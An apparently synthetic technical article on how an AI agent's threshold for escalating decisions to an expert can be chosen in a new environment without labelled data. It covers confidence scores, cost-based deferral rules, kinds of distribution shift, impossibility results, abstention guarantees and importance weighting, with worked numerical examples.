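# Choosing when an agent should ask for help in a new environment without labels from it

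## How an escalation threshold works and what changes in a new environment

An automated agent escalates when it hands a decision to an expert, human or machine, instead of acting alone. A program that classifies skin lesions can pass a doubtful photograph to a dermatologist, a small language model can pass a hard question to a larger and more expensive one, and a robot can hand control to an operator. Researchers often call the agent the novice and its helper the expert. Asking an expert takes money, time or attention, so the novice needs a rule for when to ask. The usual rule compares a confidence score, a number the novice computes for each decision, with an escalation threshold. The novice escalates if the score is below the threshold and acts otherwise.

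Developers normally set the threshold in the source domain, the environment where they trained the novice and know which of its decisions were right. The agent is then deployed in a target domain, such as another hospital or a group of customers with different questions. The developers still have to choose a threshold for this domain, even though they may have no right answers from it.

The escalation rate is the share of decisions that go to the expert, and coverage is the share that the novice makes itself. Selective risk is the novice's error rate on those decisions. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but not always. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots selective risk against coverage for EfficientNet-V2-XL, a strong image classifier. No threshold brought the risk below 5%, and at low coverage, raising the threshold increased the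 risk. The confidence score caused the problem. When Cattelan and Silva rescaled the outputs used to compute it, the same classifier reached 2% risk at 55.3% coverage.

### Confidence scores

A classifier typically produces one raw number per possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The most common confidence score is the highest probability. Another is the margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest. A third is entropy, −Σ p log p over all the answers, which measures how widely the probability is spread, so a low value counts as confident.

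These scores can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a classifier gives its three possible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for one input, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The highest probability is the same for both, but the second input is safer by the margin (0.25 against 0.10) and riskier by entropy (1.04 against 0.94, using natural logarithms).

Another family of scores ignores the output probabilities and measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal feature space. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe two common versions. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together, and the nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the k-th closest training example. The reasoning is that a novice makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. However, Kamath,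 Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, warn that abstaining on every outlier is too cautious, because question-answering models get many unfamiliar questions right.

The simple scores do well on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared several on a classifier of small colour images, measuring the probability that a random error gets a lower confidence than a random correct answer. This probability was 0.92 for both the highest probability and entropy, and 0.82 for a simple distance to the centre of the predicted class. All the test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result doesn't show how distance would do in a new environment, where one would expect it to help.

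Most measures of a confidence score depend only on how well it ranks correct decisions above wrong ones. Calibration is stricter, requiring that 80% of decisions with confidence 0.8 be correct. Kamath and colleagues stress this difference, which matters for any threshold moved between environments, because a threshold of 0.8 keeps its meaning only if the error rate at that score stays the same.

### The cost rule

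Take all the decisions with a given score. Let a be the novice's chance of error on them and b the expert's. Write L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of asking. Acting alone costs aL on average. Asking costs c for certain, plus bL on average because experts err too. The novice should therefore escalate when aL > c + bL, or

a − b > c / L.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that this rule, applied input by input with L set to 1, has the lowest expected cost of any rule. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same condition for a language model that can hand over to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the weaker one should escalate at its last step when its own chance of being right is below q − c/L. With an expert who is always right, the threshold becomes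 1 − c/L, a form of Chow's rule, which is named after a 1970 paper.

For example, suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, asking carries a penalty of 0.1, and the expert errs on 1% of decisions. The expected penalty for asking is then 0.11, so the novice should escalate wherever its own error rate is above 11%. In this example, the novice's scores fall into three bands.

| Confidence band | Share of decisions | Novice's error rate in the source | Novice's error rate in the target |
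|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 15% |
| Middle | 30% | 8% | 35% |
| Low | 10% | 30% | 60% |

In the source domain, only the low band has an error rate above 11%, so the agent escalates only that band. Acting alone in the other two bands adds 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.036 to the mean loss per decision, and escalating the low band adds 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011. The total is 0.047, compared with 0.066 for never asking and 0.11 for always asking.

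In the target domain the bands keep their shares, but all three error rates are above 11%, so the best policy is to ask every time, at a cost of 0.11. The old threshold still sends only the low band to the expert, at a cost of 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.011 = 0.206, nearly twice as much. Three quarters of the excess comes from the middle band, even though it is half the size of the high band, because the novice's error rate there is much further above 11%. This agrees with a general result of Jitkrittum and colleagues that a wrong choice between acting and asking adds a cost equal to the difference between a − b and c/L.

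The bands in the example still rank in the right order, but this may not hold in a new environment. In tests on corrupted images and on cancer-detection data from a different hospital, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that the ranking got worse as the shift grew.

It also holds the expert's error rate at 1%, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The cost rule compares the novice's error rate with the expert's, while a confidence threshold uses only the novice's. If the expert erred on 20% of target decisions, asking would cost 0.30 and the novice should keep the high band. A threshold on the novice's confidence is enough when the expert is about equally reliable everywhere, but it can fail badly when the expert is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with an expert model trained mostly on dogs. The confidence rule was liable to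 send the expert pictures of other things that the general classifier was unsure about, and the expert was no help with those.

The rule requires true error rates, and a novice has only estimates of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, cautions against Chow's rule for this reason. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that in the simplest case, where the novice overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by that amount. An agent that decides in words whether to escalate, with no threshold set for it, can have a poor threshold even before its environment changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight such language models by telling each one how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimating the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%. For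 Llama 3.3 70B the fitted value was above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) likewise found that help-seeking rates differed between conditions in which help had the same expected value.

### Kinds of shift

The error rate in a band can rise for different reasons. Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it.

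Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the right answer to each input, stays the same. Heng and Soh give the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of cats. (Their definition is looser and requires only that the set of possible labels stays the same.) A fixed novice responds to each input as before, so its chance of error on that input does not change. The error rate of a band can still change, because a band contains many different inputs. Suppose photographs and paintings both land in the high band, and the novice errs on 2% of the photographs there and 15% of the paintings. As paintings replace photographs, the band's error rate rises from 2% to 15%.

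Under label shift, the frequencies of the right answers, P(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes label shift and covariate shift as the two cases that most existing work covers. For example, a disease may become more common but keep the same symptoms. If 10% of patients have it in the source and 30% in the target, then by Bayes' theorem, symptoms that meant a 20% chance of disease in the source mean a 49% chance in the target. The answer "healthy" drops from 80% likely to be right to 51%, but an uncorrected novice would still report 80%.

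*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a drop in a system that sorts user requests by intent. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the decisions accepted under the old threshold were correct. Reweighting the source data by the exact new frequencies brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

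The right answer for a given input can also change, so that P(y | x) is different in the target. Much of the literature calls this concept shift. For example, a website tightens its rules, and comments that moderators used to allow now break them. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between inputs and answers has changed in an unknown way. If the inputs look the same as before, comparing old and new inputs won't reveal the change. Priye and colleagues found that only fresh labels helped in this case, but the corrected system accepted about half as many requests as before when the change was mild, and none when it was twice as severe.

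An operator would like to know which kind of shift has occurred before choosing a remedy. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in its setting, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The operator has to use knowledge of the environment to choose between them. For example, a doctor may have reason to think that a disease has spread while its symptoms have not changed.

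### Unlabelled observations, or nothing at all

What an operator can do depends on what data they have from the target domain. In the easier case they have unlabelled observations, such as a thousand scans that a hospital sends ahead without diagnoses. In the harder case they have nothing, as when a manufacturer must set a robot's threshold before the first customer buys it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) call the first case unsupervised domain adaptation and the second domain generalization. They argue that any choice of settings for an unseen environment rests on assumptions about how it relates to the old ones. YRC-0, a version of the problem for agents described in *Problem setting*, duo-ai's guide to software for pairs of agents, belongs to the harder case because neither the expert nor the target tasks are present in training.

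An operator can set an escalation rate using only unlabelled observations. The novice scores each observation, and the share of scores below the threshold estimates the rate. To escalate 20% of decisions, the operator sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores. With a random sample of 1,000 observations from the new environment, the standard error of the resulting rate is about 1.3 percentage points.

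Selective risk, by contrast, can't be measured without labels, because measuring it means counting errors, and the target domain has no labelled decisions to start with. Where labels exist, a fairly small number can be enough. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true selective risk is 5%, 179 labelled decisions from those the novice accepts give an 80% chance of certifying that the risk is below 10%.

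The old threshold escalates 10% of decisions in both the source and the target, and the distribution of scores over the three bands is identical, but the selective risk rises from 4.0% to 21.7%. An operator who watched only the scores would see no change, and without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data would show whether the risk had changed.

Keeping the rate fixed also changes the implied cost of asking. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a cap on the share of escalated decisions is equivalent to some cost of asking. In the source, escalating just the low band is the best policy for any cost between 0.07 and 0.29. In the target, the same policy is best only for a cost between 0.34 and 0.59, so an operator who holds the rate at 10% acts as if the cost had risen from the first range to the second. If the expert has time for only one case in ten, the rate is still the right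 quantity to set, and the novice's ranking determines how well those cases are chosen.

Without any data from the target environment, the operator can't control even the escalation rate. A threshold that escalated 10% of decisions in the source might escalate 2% or 60% in the target. Once the agent is running, the operator can use the inputs it receives to correct the rate. This takes some care for agents that act over many steps, because whoever acts now affects what the agent observes next. So a log of the novice working alone gives only a rough idea of how often it would ask for help if an expert were available.

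## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

With enough unlabelled observations from the target domain, an operator can estimate its distribution of inputs, P(x), as precisely as they like. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that P(x) and complete knowledge of the source determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possibility for P(y | x), the probability of each correct label given the input.

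To prove this, suppose each input has two possible answers, and the data and assumptions allow two versions of P(y | x), A and B, which differ on some inputs. Take a classifier that gives each of those inputs the answer that is less likely under A than under B. Its error rate is higher under A, but the operator observes the same thing in both cases. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes the operator has perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs.

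Assuming covariate shift leaves a single possibility, provided every target input can also occur in the source, because P(y | x) is then the same as before. Assuming label shift does too, as long as the distribution of inputs for one answer isn't a mixture of the distributions for others. The operator can then work out the new frequencies of the answers from the new mix of inputs and get P(y | x) from Bayes' theorem. The two assumptions generally lead to different accuracies, so Garg and colleagues conclude that no single estimator, including their own, ATC, works for every shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers that adapt to a new domain. Each relies on a condition that its users have to assume, so each fails in some setting.

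### The same data with two error rates

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. To put numbers on their example, suppose a blood marker follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in healthy people and on 2 in sick people. In the source, 10% of patients are sick, and the best classifier calls a patient sick if the marker is above 2.1. It is wrong about 7.0% of patients. In the target, the operator sees marker levels but no diagnoses, and the levels fit a mix of 70% healthy curve and 30% sick curve.

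Under label shift, 30% of the target patients are sick. The classifier misses 53.9% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 1.8% of healthy ones, so its error rate is 0.30 × 0.539 + 0.70 × 0.018, or 17.4%.

Under covariate shift, each marker level carries the same chance of disease as in the source. High levels are more common in the target, so the share of patients who are sick rises, but only to 18%. To get the error rate, the operator weights each source error by p_t(x)/p_s(x), the ratio of the target input density to the source input density at that marker level, which gives 10.4%.

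Covariate shift and label shift both fit the unlabelled data perfectly. An operator who assumes covariate shift when label shift has occurred will underestimate the error rate by seven percentage points.

Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier in their example. This claim is slightly too strong because of a sign error near the end of the derivation. The two rates are equal if half of the source patients are sick and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves. The general conclusion still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

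### Two targets with different best thresholds

To see the effect on an escalation threshold in the same example, suppose the classifier's confidence is the probability of its answer in the source data. With the costs from the previous section, the novice should ask wherever its error rate is above 11%.

Under covariate shift, the novice's confidence remains accurate, so the best threshold is 89%. Under label shift, the novice is overconfident when it calls a patient healthy. When it reports an 89% chance of health, the true chance is 68%, and the best single threshold is about 97%.

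| Escalation threshold | Share escalated | Mean cost under covariate shift | Mean cost under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 31% | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| 97% | 51% | 0.061 | 0.073 |

The wrong threshold costs 17 or 18% more than the right one in either target. The escalation rate can't be used to detect the mistake, because a given threshold escalates the same patients in both targets. But at the 89% threshold, selective risk is 2.5% under covariate shift and 7.6% under label shift.

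The example is mild because the operator considers only two well-behaved kinds of shift. Without that restriction, the novice could be right or wrong about any group of target inputs, as in the three-band example, where the scores looked the same in both domains.

Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would not determine the threshold for asking. Suppose a novice makes half its decisions with high confidence and half with low confidence, and its overall error rate in the target environment is known to be 10%. If the error rate is 10% in both halves, the novice should never ask. If it is 2% in the high-confidence half and 18% in the low-confidence half, the novice should ask about every decision in the low-confidence half. To set a threshold, the operator needs the error rate at each level of confidence, which an accuracy estimator does not provide.

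### The older impossibility theorems

Similar results had appeared earlier in research on domain adaptation, where the aim is to learn a classifier for the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that researchers had used to justify it:

- covariate shift;
- similar inputs, meaning that no two classifiers in the chosen class disagree much more often in one domain than in the other;
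- a shared good classifier, meaning that some classifier in the class has a low error rate in both domains.

If the source and target have similar inputs and one classifier does well on both, even a learner that only trains on the source will do well on the target. If either condition is missing, assuming covariate shift doesn't make up for it. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is then a target on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

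One construction by Ben-David and colleagues places the inputs on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, and the right answer to all of them is 0. The target contains only the even-numbered points. Covariate shift holds whatever the answers to the even points are, because no point occurs in both domains. In one possible target the answer to every even point is 1, and in another it is 0. The learner gets the same data either way, so its error rates on the two targets add up to 100%. They point out that letting the domains overlap by giving each missing point a tiny probability makes no difference, because a finite sample would hardly ever include it.

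Suppose a novice in this setting answers 0 everywhere and can ask for help at a total cost of 0.11. It should never ask in one target and always ask in the other. Always asking costs 0.11 in both, whereas acting alone could cost 1 per decision, so an operator who wants to guard against the worst case has to send every decision to the expert.

Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting the source data to resemble the target can increase the target error. In their example, two tasks have the same source data and the same target inputs. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero in the first task, but raises it from zero to 100% in the second, where the target labels are flipped. Only the first task satisfies covariate shift, and the learner cannot tell which task it faces.

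Another popular approach is to train a network so that its internal features look alike in the source and target domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that matching features and a small source error do not guarantee success in the target.

Even when the assumptions are strong enough, the learner can need too much data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a very favourable case, which is set out in detail in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). Every target input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, the labelling rule is fixed, and all target inputs have the same right answer, so one labelled target example would solve the problem. Without that example, the learner has to find source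 examples that coincide with target inputs. The total number of source and target examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For inputs made of 64 yes-or-no features, with an allowed error of 10% and a 10% chance of failure, the bound is about 3.3 billion examples. Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

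### No target sample at all

A developer who must choose a threshold before seeing any target input is worse off. *Domain adaptation* (Ben-David and others, 2012) shows that, for learners that must choose from a fixed class of classifiers, a larger source sample can't in general make up for the missing target inputs.

The counterexample uses three points in a row. The correct label is 1 for the outer points and 0 for the middle point. The classifiers are half-spaces, which assign one label to each side of a straight boundary, so none of them gets all three points right. The source contains all three points, while the target contains the middle point and one of the outer points in equal shares. Each possible target has a perfect classifier, but a learner without data from the target must use the same classifier for both, and will be wrong half the time on at least one of them. With a few unlabelled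 target inputs, it could identify which outer point to ignore.

Confidence thresholds are a restricted class in the same way, because they treat all inputs with the same score alike. Suppose some photographs and some paintings both get a confidence of 0.85, and the novice errs on 2% of these photographs and 20% of these paintings. At this score, the novice should act if the target contains only photographs and ask if it contains only paintings. Either mistake adds 0.09 to the expected loss per decision, using the values above. Source data can reveal both error rates but not which kind of picture the customer has.

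Learners without a fixed class can do better. Redko and colleagues report a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the answer of the closest source example. The guarantee needs no target data if the labelling rule is fixed and smooth and the source covers the target reasonably well. However, the number of source examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The formula gives more than 10³⁷ examples for ten dimensions, a fairly smooth rule, inputs at least half as common in the source as in the target, and 10% for both the error and the chance of failure.

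These are worst cases, and classifiers often do well in new environments. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, try to explain this by assuming that some way of representing the inputs makes the two domains alike. In their example, each input has two coordinates, and the learner knows that one of them is the right one to use, but not which. If one coordinate predicts the source answers badly, the learner can rule it out from source data alone. If both predict the source answers well, but on one of them the target inputs lie far from any source input, the learner can rule that one out from unlabelled target data. If both fit all the available data but predict different target answers, the learner needs a few labels. An operator can apply the same test to thresholds by listing the explanations of the shift that still fit the data and checking whether they lead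 to different thresholds.

### Guarantees for an agent that may abstain

The learners in these theorems have to answer every input. If they may abstain, guarantees become possible under covariate shift of any size, including inputs that never occur in the source. The main framework is PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020. P stands for the source distribution and Q for the target. As Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, define it, the learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and must produce a classifier that meets two conditions for a chosen ε:

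- on a target input, the probability that it answers and is wrong is at most ε;
- on a source input, the probability that it abstains is at most ε.

The second condition stops the classifier from meeting the first by abstaining on everything. It also limits abstention in the target through the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The classifier abstains with probability at most ε in the source, so it abstains with probability at most ε plus this distance in the target.

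PQ learning's error condition counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so it doesn't directly bound selective risk. With ε at 1% and a distance of 0.6, the classifier might answer only 39% of target inputs. The selective risk could then be as high as 1/39, or about 2.6%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention instead, which is closer to the cost rule for escalation. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs α. With n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target examples, their method has an expected cost per target input of at most

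α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

Here TV is the total variation distance and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. The bound applies to questions with two possible answers.

The method trains a classifier on the source, then considers every rule in the class that agrees with all the source labels, since any of them might be the true one. It chooses a probability of abstaining on each target input to minimize the worst-case loss over these rules. It does not need to estimate P or Q. Its bound is similar to the one an operator could get by abstaining on exactly the target inputs outside the source's coverage, but the method doesn't need to know which inputs those are.

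For example, take α = 0.11, a distance of 0.3 and a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the bound is 0.033 + 0.030 = 0.063, well below the penalty of 0.11 for asking every time. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the bound is 0.26, which is too high to be useful. It takes about 3,500 to bring the bound below 0.11. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the second term usually makes the bound meaningless.

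The total variation term can also be too pessimistic. Suppose two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different noise in every image. The distance between the hospitals is close to 1, even if the noise has no effect on the novice, and the guarantee is no better than asking every time. Kalai and Kanade give a refined bound that helps when the domains overlap. If no target input is more than k times as common as in the source, the distance term disappears and the second term grows by a factor of k. Suppose paintings make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, and nothing else differs. With a million examples and the other numbers as before, the bound falls from 0.050 to 0.004. So with enough data, the agent has to ask for help only on inputs that are very rare or missing in the source.

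Computation is a further obstacle. Goel and colleagues note that every earlier PQ algorithm relied on a subroutine that is computationally infeasible even for simple classes. They give faster algorithms for classes such as half-spaces and decision trees, but these need the source inputs to follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. They also study a cruder kind of abstention, where the learner may reject the whole target once it detects a shift. Their algorithms for this tolerate a moderate shift, whereas earlier ones could reject a target after a tiny one.

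### What the guarantees assume and what an acting agent breaks

All of these abstention guarantees depend on conditions that are easier to meet when sorting pictures than when acting over many steps.

Kalai and Kanade assume a fixed labelling rule, as covariate shift requires. But the right action for an agent depends on what happens next. Two buildings may look identical to a robot's camera, but if a door opens inwards in one and outwards in the other, the right action for the same image differs. The shift is then not a covariate shift, and the guarantee does not apply. Giving the agent more of the relevant information, such as a plan of the building, can sometimes make the labelling rule fixed again.

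They also assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility. Goel and colleagues relax this assumption, but their error guarantee then depends on how well the best classifier in the class does on both domains combined. This is the shared good classifier of Ben-David and colleagues again, and it can't be checked without target labels. For an agent, the true rule is a policy for acting well. A class rich enough to contain that policy will usually also contain many policies that agree on the source and disagree in the target, so the method would abstain on most unfamiliar inputs.

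The guarantees need unlabelled target inputs too, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that PQ learning is impossible without them. Those inputs must also come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier's decisions. An acting agent breaks this condition because its observations depend on who acted before, so changing the threshold changes the target distribution. Small shifts can also accumulate over an episode. If the inputs at each step shift independently by a total variation distance of 0.01, the distance between the distributions of 100-step episodes can reach 0.63.

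These bounds add up separate losses, at most 1 for each error and α for each abstention. They don't account for how an agent's early mistake can make all its later steps fail, or how one well-timed request for help can prevent many errors.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having the agent decide once, from the task description, whether to attempt the whole task or hand it over. In many applications, this choice doesn't affect which tasks arrive next, so a sample of task descriptions from the target environment can serve as the unlabelled data. The developer still has to assume that whether the agent succeeds depends on the description in the same way as before, and the agent can't ask for help partway through a task.

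## Importance weighting and where it breaks

Importance weighting lets an operator estimate any threshold's expected loss in the target without target labels, provided the shift is a covariate shift and the source contains every kind of target input. It weights each source outcome by how common its input is in the target relative to the source.

### The weighted cost of a threshold

Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the source and q(x) for its probability in the target. The importance weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If ℓ(x) is the average loss on input x, the average loss in the target is

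Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x).

The left side is an average over the target, and the right side is an average over the source, where the operator knows the outcomes. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same on both sides. The operator can therefore get an unbiased estimate of the target loss by taking source examples that the novice did not train on, multiplying each loss by its weight, and averaging the results. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) credits this use of weights to Sugiyama and colleagues, who proposed it in 2007 for choosing between models.

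For an escalation threshold τ, the loss is the cost of a decision. Let s be the novice's confidence on source example i, let e be 1 if the novice is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the expert. With the costs L and c from the cost rule, example i costs

- k(τ) = L·e if s ≥ τ, because the novice acts;
- k(τ) = c + L·h if s < τ, because the expert decides.

The estimated cost of a threshold τ is the mean of w·k(τ) over the source examples. The operator computes this for each candidate threshold, using the same weights each time, and picks the threshold with the lowest estimated cost. To estimate selective risk, the operator divides the total weight of the novice's errors above τ by the total weight of all examples above τ. Estimating the escalation rate, as before, requires only the unlabelled target scores.

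### A rare input that becomes common

Suppose an odd type of input, such as scans from an old machine, makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. The novice errs on 20% of odd inputs and 2% of the others, so its error rate is 2.2% in the source and 11% in the target. Each odd input has a weight of 50, and every other input about 0.505.

In a sample of 1,000 source examples, about ten are odd, and those ten carry half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, is

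(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 25,252 ≈ 40.

The estimate is about as noisy as one from 40 labelled target examples, and its odd-type part uses only ten cases. There is a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance that the novice gets all ten right, in which case the operator would conclude that the novice never errs on half of the target.

Choosing a threshold can go wrong even more often. Suppose the odd inputs all score between 0.80 and 0.90, the others score higher, and asking incurs a total loss of 0.11. A threshold of 0.90 is best, because it escalates the odd inputs and gives a loss of 0.065 per decision. A threshold of 0.80 escalates nothing and gives a loss of 0.11. But if the novice makes at most one error on the ten odd examples, which happens 38% of the time, the estimated loss is lower at 0.80.

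A general bound on the noise uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. You and colleagues take the bound from a 2010 paper by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri. For losses between 0 and 1 and a true target loss of R, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most

d_{α+1}(q‖p) · R^{1−1/α} − R²,

where d_{α+1}(q‖p) is the exponential form of the divergence and the operator may choose any α of 1 or more. With α = 1, the divergence term is the mean squared weight, which is 25.25 here. For 1,000 examples this limits the standard error to 16 percentage points. As α grows, the divergence term approaches the largest weight, 50, and the limit falls to 7.4 points. The actual standard error is 7.1 points, on a true error rate of 11%.

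### An input type that the source lacks

Now suppose the source has no odd inputs. Their weight would be infinite, but no source example has that weight, so odd inputs never enter the sum. The source examples all have equal weights, so the effective sample size rises to 1,000. If the operator divides by the total weight, the estimated error rate is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the novice got every odd input wrong and the true rate were 51%.

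The true weights now average 0.5 instead of 1 because half of the target has no counterpart in the source. This is one warning sign, but dividing by the total weight hides it. Even if an operator notices the problem, weighting can't make up for the missing half.

As Ben-David and colleagues noted, a tiny overlap hardly helps. If odd inputs make up 0.01% of the source, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The effective sample size calculated from a sample with no odd inputs is 1,000, but dividing 1,000 by the true mean squared weight gives 0.4.

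### Estimating the weights

The operator rarely knows p and q, and estimating each of them separately is hard for images or text. The usual method turns the problem into classification. The operator mixes source and target inputs, labels each with its domain, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If d(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, Bayes' theorem gives

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · d(x) / (1 − d(x)),

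where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target inputs in the mix. This needs no information about the right answers.

With 1,000 inputs from each domain, the mix contains about ten odd inputs from the source and 500 from the target, so d should be about 0.98 for the odd type. A small change in d near this value changes the weight a lot. The table assumes plenty of labelled examples and weights normalised to sum to one, so all the differences come from the classifier.

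| Classifier's probability for an odd input | Weight | Odd type's share of total weight | Estimated target error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 32 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 49% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 66% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 95% | 19% |

Tibshirani and colleagues found that a random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. A cap makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In the example, capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size from 40 to 287, but the estimated error rate falls to 5%, less than half the true value. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) fits the capped weights directly, which is easier than fitting the full ratio first and then capping it.

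Logistic regression has long been a popular classifier for this purpose, but *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) was the first paper to prove that it gives accurate target averages from a finite sample. The proof requires both domains to belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Its upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as B⁴D/ε⁸, where B measures the distance between the domains, D is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error therefore multiplies the bound by 256, though far fewer samples may be enough in practice. Estimating the ratio can be prohibitively hard for high-dimensional data such as images, according to *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a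 method that avoids it.

A second model can make up for some of the error in the weights. The operator trains it on source outcomes to predict the loss on each input, averages its predictions over the target inputs, and uses the weighted source examples only to correct its errors. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) analyses this idea for training a predictor. The leading term in its bound is proportional to the product of the error in the weights and the error in the second model, so two moderately good models can give a good result. But the second model has to extrapolate to inputs that the source lacks, and no source examples can correct its predictions there.

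*IW-GAE* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) tries to estimate the novice's accuracy at each level of confidence, which is the most important quantity for setting a threshold. The method sorts inputs into groups by their highest softmax probability and computes a weighted accuracy for each group. It looks for weights that also reproduce the accuracy already known from the source. This check assumes that the novice is equally likely to be right on every target input in a group, so it can mislead when photographs and paintings with different error rates share a group. The method's error bound also grows with the largest weight in the group.

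### Deep Embedded Validation

The divergence between two domains is fixed as long as the operator compares raw inputs. Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), the method that You and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the features inside the trained network instead. If the network has learned to make the two domains' features look alike, the weights become less extreme. For each candidate model, DEV works as follows:

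1. Split the labelled source data into a training set and a validation set, and train the model.
2. Compute the model's features for the source training inputs, the validation inputs and the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Train a small classifier to tell source training features from target features.
4. Turn its probabilities into weights for the validation examples, and multiply each validation loss by its weight.
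5. Take the mean, correct it with a control variate, and choose the candidate with the lowest result.

An operator could choose between thresholds for one novice in the same way. The features don't depend on the threshold, so steps 1 to 4 need only one classifier.

A control variate is a quantity that has a known average and tends to go wrong together with the estimate. DEV uses the weights themselves, which should average 1. The corrected estimate is

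mean(wℓ) + η · (mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w).

The best η multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights. In the odd-type example, ρ² is about 0.20, so the standard error falls from 7.1 to 6.3 percentage points. The correction removes the error from drawing eight or twelve odd inputs instead of ten, but not the larger error from chance variation in how many of them the novice got wrong.

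You et al. state that the estimate remains unbiased when the weights are computed from features. Besides covariate shift, this requires that inputs with the same features have the same average loss in both domains. Training the features to look alike across domains can break this condition. Suppose the network gives odd and ordinary inputs the same distribution of features. All the weights are then 1, the effective sample size is 1,000, and the estimated error rate is 2.2%, the source value, although the true rate is 11%. The variance is small because the features no longer reflect the shift.

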